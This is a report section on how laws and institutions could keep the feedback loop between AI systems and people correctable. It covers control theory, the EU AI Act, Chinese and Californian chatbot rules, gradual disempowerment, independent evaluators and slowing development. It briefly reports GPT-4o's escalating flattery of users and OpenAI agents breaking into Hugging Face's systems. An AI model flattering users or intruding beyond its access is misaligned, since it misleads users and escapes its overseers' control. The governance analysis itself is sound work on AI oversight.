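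OpenAI has published the prompts, the answers and the participants' criteria, so anyone could, without a company's permission, put the same questions to new people in 2030 and compare the answers. AI had already influenced the 2025 answers, but no later survey could recreate them.

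## Laws and institutions that could keep the loop correctable

A survey can show that people's views have changed, but someone also needs the power to act on the result. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in four days because it controlled the model. To do the same across an industry, a government would need its own measurements, legal powers and staff. Control theory, the branch of engineering for keeping a system on course, suggests four tests for such a regulator. It must measure the right quantity, act faster than that quantity changes, have enough different responses, and stay outside the influence of whatever it regulates.

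### Four tests for a regulator

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The paper cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator needs a model of what it regulates. For the feedback loop between people and AI, that model has to include the people. Most official measurements, such as error rates, cover only the AI system. A regulator who relied on these alone would not notice if users were getting worse at spotting the system's errors.

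Speed matters because a change can keep growing while officials decide what to do. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year. Suppose a company releases a new chatbot every three months, and each release multiplies an unwanted change by 1.2. If a regulator takes two years to respond, eight more releases will have come out, and the change will be 4.3 times as large as when the regulator measured it.

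Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, concerns the number of different responses. In its simplest form,

number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

This holds if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when they meet the same response. Suppose chatbots can cause 12 kinds of harm and a regulator can only issue a warning, a fine or a ban. Even if the regulator always chooses the best response, the 12 harms will lead to at least four different outcomes, so it can't bring every case to the one result it wants.

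Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a regulator can do from what it will do. A regulator whose only strong power is to ban a product may never use that power once millions of people depend on the product. Smaller powers, such as ordering a company to change a default setting, would then be more useful.

AI regulators need sources of information that are independent of the systems they oversee. A thermostat mounted above a radiator measures the radiator's heat and leaves the rest of the room cold. Regulators risk a similar error because they often rely on companies for data, and officials may summarise complaints and draft rules with the same chatbots their voters use. No regulator can be completely independent of its society, but it can keep some measurements that AI has not influenced, such as old survey answers or supervised exams.

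### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have arranged their lives around the technology, which makes it hard to change. OpenAI could have given GPT-4o a different personality before its release without upsetting anyone, but when the company changed the personality a year later, users grieved for the old one.

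Late correction can still work, as it did for the ozone layer, an example Chin and colleagues mention. Scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has gradually recovered. But thinner ozone did not change how scientists measured ozone or make anyone prefer less of it. An AI system can change the people who would have to notice the harm, so they may never notice it. This is worse than Collingridge's dilemma, in which people eventually discover the harm.

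Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that stay easy to change, so that people can correct mistakes they did not foresee. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Several of the AI proposals discussed below follow his recommendation.

### The EU's duty on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant biased against applicants from one group. If the employer retrains it on the assistant's decisions, the bias may grow.

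The duty covers only a small part of the loop. High-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. That list does not include video feeds or a general chatbot that advises someone about a quarrel.

The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also interprets the duty as applying only to online learning, in which a model updates continuously as new data arrives. Chatbot companies instead usually collect data, train a new version and then release it. The analysis suggests that the Act's general accuracy requirement may still oblige developers to deal with feedback loops in such systems, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

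Article 15 requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, but the Act doesn't define the word. According to the analysis, engineers could measure consistency by how little a score varies over time. A loop that has settled in a bad state would then count as highly consistent, because its score hardly varies. The developer also chooses the accuracy measure, and a system can look more robust on one measure than on another.

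Article 15 does not limit how an output may come back as an input, so on a plain reading it could cover outputs that return through people. If recruiters learned a bias from the hiring assistant, as people learned one from a neural network in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, their later decisions would carry it into the training data, and a developer who checked only the software would miss this.

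Nobody can enforce the duty yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed its original start date of 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

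The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, about three and a half years before the duty will first apply. A company that released a new version every three months would release 14 in that time. At a gain of 1.2 per release, an unwanted change would grow about thirteenfold.

The Act also requires developers to monitor their high-risk systems after release, partly to catch risks from systems that keep learning. Developers must also report serious incidents, which the AI Act Explorer says include deaths, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights. These reports would be useful after a disaster, but a gradual loss of skill or a growing taste for flattery would probably never lead to a report.

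The amendments also changed what people can learn about AI systems. More companies may now process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, which makes errors in the data easier to find. But employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to help them learn, so fewer people may be able to detect errors at work.

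### Manipulation and companion chatbots

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

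To prove a violation, authorities have to show what someone would have decided without the AI system. In Kanwal and Tran's model, this is the comparison path that nobody can observe. The ban also focuses on decisions and harm, so it fits a chatbot that tricks a man into emptying his savings account much better than one that slowly makes him less tolerant of criticism.

The 2026 amendments added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A developer can violate the ban without intending to produce such material if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that the developer observes or others report. This correction requirement is close to a working control loop, but it depends on an investigator being able to see the harm in a single image.

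China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address emotional dependence more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have barred companies from designing products to replace social contact or to make users addicted. It would have required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have needed separate consent to train models on users' conversations, which would have limited how much users influenced by one model could shape the next.

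These measurements are close to what a regulator of the feedback loop would want. But they also require a company to monitor its users' feelings, and the company could use what it learns to deepen their dependence. In an authoritarian state, officials might want that information for other reasons. The rules had some effect before they applied. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

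California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Legislators removed the part of the bill that dealt most directly with how companies make people come back, a restriction on unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot.

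| Rule | Part of the loop | What someone measures | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 15 | Biased outputs that return as inputs | Accuracy, on measures the developer chooses | None until December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU, Article 5 | Influence on people's decisions | Distorted decisions and significant harm | Fines by national authorities |
| China's 2026 rules | Emotional dependence, and training on conversations | In the draft, users' emotions, dependence and time spent | Government regulators |
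| California's SB 243 | Harm to users in crisis, and long sessions by minors | Referrals to crisis services, which companies must report from July 2027 | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's count of crisis referrals is hard to interpret. If a company reports 2,000 referrals one year and 4,000 the next, more users may be in crisis, or its chatbot may have become better at recognising them. The state could tell these explanations apart by having independent testers send every chatbot the same messages each year.

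None of the four rules requires anyone to measure whether a chatbot changes what its users want from the next one. The European and Californian rules mostly cover harms that people already recognise. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves out changes that users enjoy.

### If institutions stop needing people

All these rules assume that governments will keep wanting to protect people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove much of governments' reason to do so, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone.

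"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because the systems need their work. A government that lets its workers starve soon collects less tax, and a company that sells coffee needs customers with wages.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that money would no longer go to workers, and a strike would achieve little. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or represented.

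Individual decisions could drive this change even if nobody wants the result. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes people less useful and replacement more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the problems in different parts of society to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, shows why such links matter. Suppose losses of human influence fade in both the economy and the state, with 70% of each loss remaining after a year. If each system also passes on 40% of its loss to the other, then

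next year's loss in the economy = 0.7 × loss in the economy + 0.4 × loss in the state

and the same holds for the state with the two swapped. If both losses start at 10, they would each fall to 7 without the link. With it, they rise to 11, then to 12.1, and keep growing. Someone who studied either system alone would conclude that it was stable.

One possible reply is that political power has never depended only on usefulness. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet they vote in large numbers and receive much of what governments spend. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they gained this influence when the state needed workers.

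Norway gives a better reason for optimism, because its government earns a great deal from oil and gas, which employ only a small part of the population, yet it remains a democracy with generous public services. So a state can still serve its citizens when much of its revenue doesn't come from their work, at least if it had strong institutions before that revenue arrived. Many other oil states are autocracies, though, and Norway still needs most of its adults to work.

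People could also keep power by owning AI systems. Systems that reliably served their owners could warn them about threats to their interests and help them organise. This would work much better if ownership were widespread than if a few people owned nearly all the systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through investments or government payments, but argue that people could still lose influence relative to AI systems, which would make a growing share of economic decisions.

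Finally, the argument assumes that AI will outperform people at almost everything that institutions need. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna overestimated its AI. Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again. This example shows the limits of AI at the time, so it offers little reassurance if later systems overcome them.

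AI could remove a real safeguard, but the argument doesn't show how fast this would happen or that nothing could replace it. Governments could start tracking now whether services for citizens are maintained when revenue from taxes on wages falls. If they are, the Norwegian example will look more relevant. A decline in services while total revenue grows would support Kulveit and colleagues, who say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

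### Supervision with thresholds

The proposals for keeping the loop correctable differ in how much of each has been tried.

| Proposal | Tried so far | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring with thresholds | Safety tests that can block a release | Automatic limits on how much a product changes its users |
| Independent evaluators | Outside tests of dangerous abilities | Permanent evaluators who study the effects on users |
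| Reversible deployment | Restoring an earlier model, or rehiring staff | Regular rehearsals of doing without a system |
| Unexposed comparison groups | Experiments lasting weeks | Groups that stay unexposed for years |
| Several competing systems | A concentrated market | Rules that keep systems independent of one another |
| Slower development | Short pauses by individual companies | A pace that companies or countries agree on |

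Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, treats the governance of AI as supervisory control. Designers turn a value into a number, set a limit, monitor the system in use and intervene when it crosses the limit. His main example is a hospital system that decides which patients are urgent. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of urgent patients that the system wrongly classes as not urgent. Fairness between groups A and B becomes

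|FNR of group A − FNR of group B| ≤ ε

If ε is 3 percentage points and the system misses 8% of urgent patients in one group and 13% in the other, the 5-point gap exceeds the limit. The hospital can then call in a review board or return to an earlier version of the system. Basir also has the system pass a case to a person when its uncertainty is too high. He gives illustrative examples rather than trial results, so they show how an institution could write such rules but not whether it would follow them.

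A regulator could use the same approach for influence on people. Suppose it surveys 1,000 users of a chatbot and 1,000 comparable non-users every quarter, on a question where both groups start evenly split. Chance alone will produce a gap between the groups of more than 2 points in over a third of surveys, but more than 5 points in only about one survey in 40. A limit of 5 points would cause about one false alarm every ten years.

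The choice of baseline matters just as much. If users drift by 1 point a quarter, the gap will pass 5 points after about a year and a half. But if the regulator compares each survey only with the one before it, it will see a change of 1 point every time, which will never trigger anything. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, whose flattery had grown over more than one update.

Stronger supervision is not always better. In the simulations in Chakraborty (2026), *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, societies with too little or too much governance could end up dominated by one side, stuck with few benefits or unable to develop freely. But the simulations are weak evidence for governance in general, because Chakraborty wrote the equations so that governance has a stabilising effect. Real institutions can also make errors worse, for example by reacting too late.

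A human supervisor may also approve whatever the AI proposes. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks Korea marketing slogan, written with help from AI, that many people took as mocking the victims of a massacre. Seven people reportedly took part in its four-stage approval, and some signed off without opening the attachments. A regulator could test its supervisors by occasionally sending them a proposal with a deliberate mistake and counting how many catch it.

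### Evaluators inside laboratories

Independent evaluators could reduce regulators' dependence on what companies choose to report. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, mainly for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

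To study the feedback loop, evaluators working inside a laboratory would benefit most from access to ratings and training data. They could then test whether changes in long-term users' ratings carry over into the next model, which outsiders can't do alone. But evaluators who spend years in a laboratory may adopt its assumptions, and may hope to work there later. Fixed terms, funding that the company doesn't control, and the right to publish without its permission would help. Evaluators also need someone with the power to act on their findings. OpenAI released the flattering update even though its own testers had doubts about it.

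### Keeping a way back

Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility step by step, as an employer promotes a worker, and demoting them when they do worse than whatever they replaced. To demote a system, an organisation needs a fallback that still works. Klarna could go back to hiring because experienced customer service workers were still available. If every company had replaced such workers ten years earlier, there might have been few left to hire.

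Restoring the old system also doesn't undo the new one's effects on the people who used it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but switching off X's algorithm did not detectably reverse its political influence. A reversible deployment would therefore have to preserve skills and relationships as well as software. For example, a hospital could have doctors read some scans without AI every month and check whether they are getting worse at it. This takes time. The doctors may also miss something the AI would have caught, so the hospital should have the AI check those scans afterwards.

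Comparison groups that have not used a system make it easier to detect such changes. Governments could create these groups by having a company release the system in randomly chosen towns a year before the others, so that nobody is permanently denied a useful product. Drug regulators already accept that some patients wait for a treatment while researchers test it. But chatbots are much easier to obtain than prescription drugs. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 because of a dispute over personal data, people there could still reach it through software that hid their location.

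### Several systems instead of one

Using several AI systems can help people notice errors if the systems make different ones. If three systems each answer 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of questions. If they all learned the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 10%, and users may trust those wrong answers more because the systems agree. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models by late 2025. They also point out that these models are broadly similar and learn from overlapping data.

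Competition may even make the systems more alike. If users choose the chatbot that pleases them most, every company has a reason to train for approval, and a company with a frank chatbot loses customers. Governments could counter this by paying for a few systems that don't depend on popularity, as some do for public broadcasters. They could also make chat history easier to move between companies, so that users who notice a problem can switch without starting over.

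### Slowing down

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt. Amodei's essay also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for international cooperation. Slower development could reduce the harm from regulatory delay even if regulators acted no faster. In the earlier example, an unwanted change grew to 4.3 times its original size over eight releases during a two-year delay. With half as many releases in those two years, it would grow to only 2.1 times.

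Slower development works if the change in people grows with each release, but does much less if it grows with each month of use. People became attached to GPT-4o over many months while it remained the default model, and a longer wait for its successor would have given them more time to become attached. Slowing down would give researchers time to study lasting effects before the product changed again, but someone would have to pay for those studies and act on the findings.

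So far, companies have mostly paused for other reasons. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A company that slows down alone may also lose users to less careful rivals, which is why Amodei's proposal includes coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an agreement that leaves out a large competitor may not last.

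### Stable values and revisable values

A regulator that did all this well could still have the wrong aim. It might try to keep people's values where they were before AI, even though people sometimes have good reasons to change them. Chakraborty proves that his model can be globally stable, meaning that it returns to the same equilibrium from any starting point. This is usually welcome in an aircraft's autopilot, but if a society's values were globally stable, the effect of a campaign against an old injustice would fade over time.

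Keeping values revisable means protecting people's ability to change them for reasons they can examine, and to change them back. If a regulator with this aim found that an AI system's users held different values from non-users, it would ask how the difference arose rather than treat it as harm in itself.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that AI can't be aligned once and for all, because people disagree about whose interests should count. Institutions therefore have to let affected people keep contesting a system's objectives. In the paper's example of predictive policing, biased arrest records lead to biased predictions, and the communities they harm most have the least access to ways of correcting the system. Average satisfaction with the police could stay steady, so a regulator who monitored only stability would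 miss the problem.

Goals can be revisable and still change slowly. Chin and colleagues think humanity should set its highest goals slowly, with enough time to see whether a new goal actually benefits people, and that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may be an advantage. A regulator could still suspend a harmful product feature within days, even if changing what counts as harmful took years of public argument.

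How the AI Act is revised depends heavily on who can start a revision. The Act requires regular review of the practices that Article 5 bans, and the 2026 amendments added a ban that victims of fake sexual images badly needed. The same amendments postponed the duty on feedback loops by at least 16 months, after companies had complained about the burden of compliance. People whom an AI system has gradually changed are less likely to complain, because they may not know it happened. A law could address this by requiring a review whenever users and a comparison group diverge too far, even if nobody has complained.
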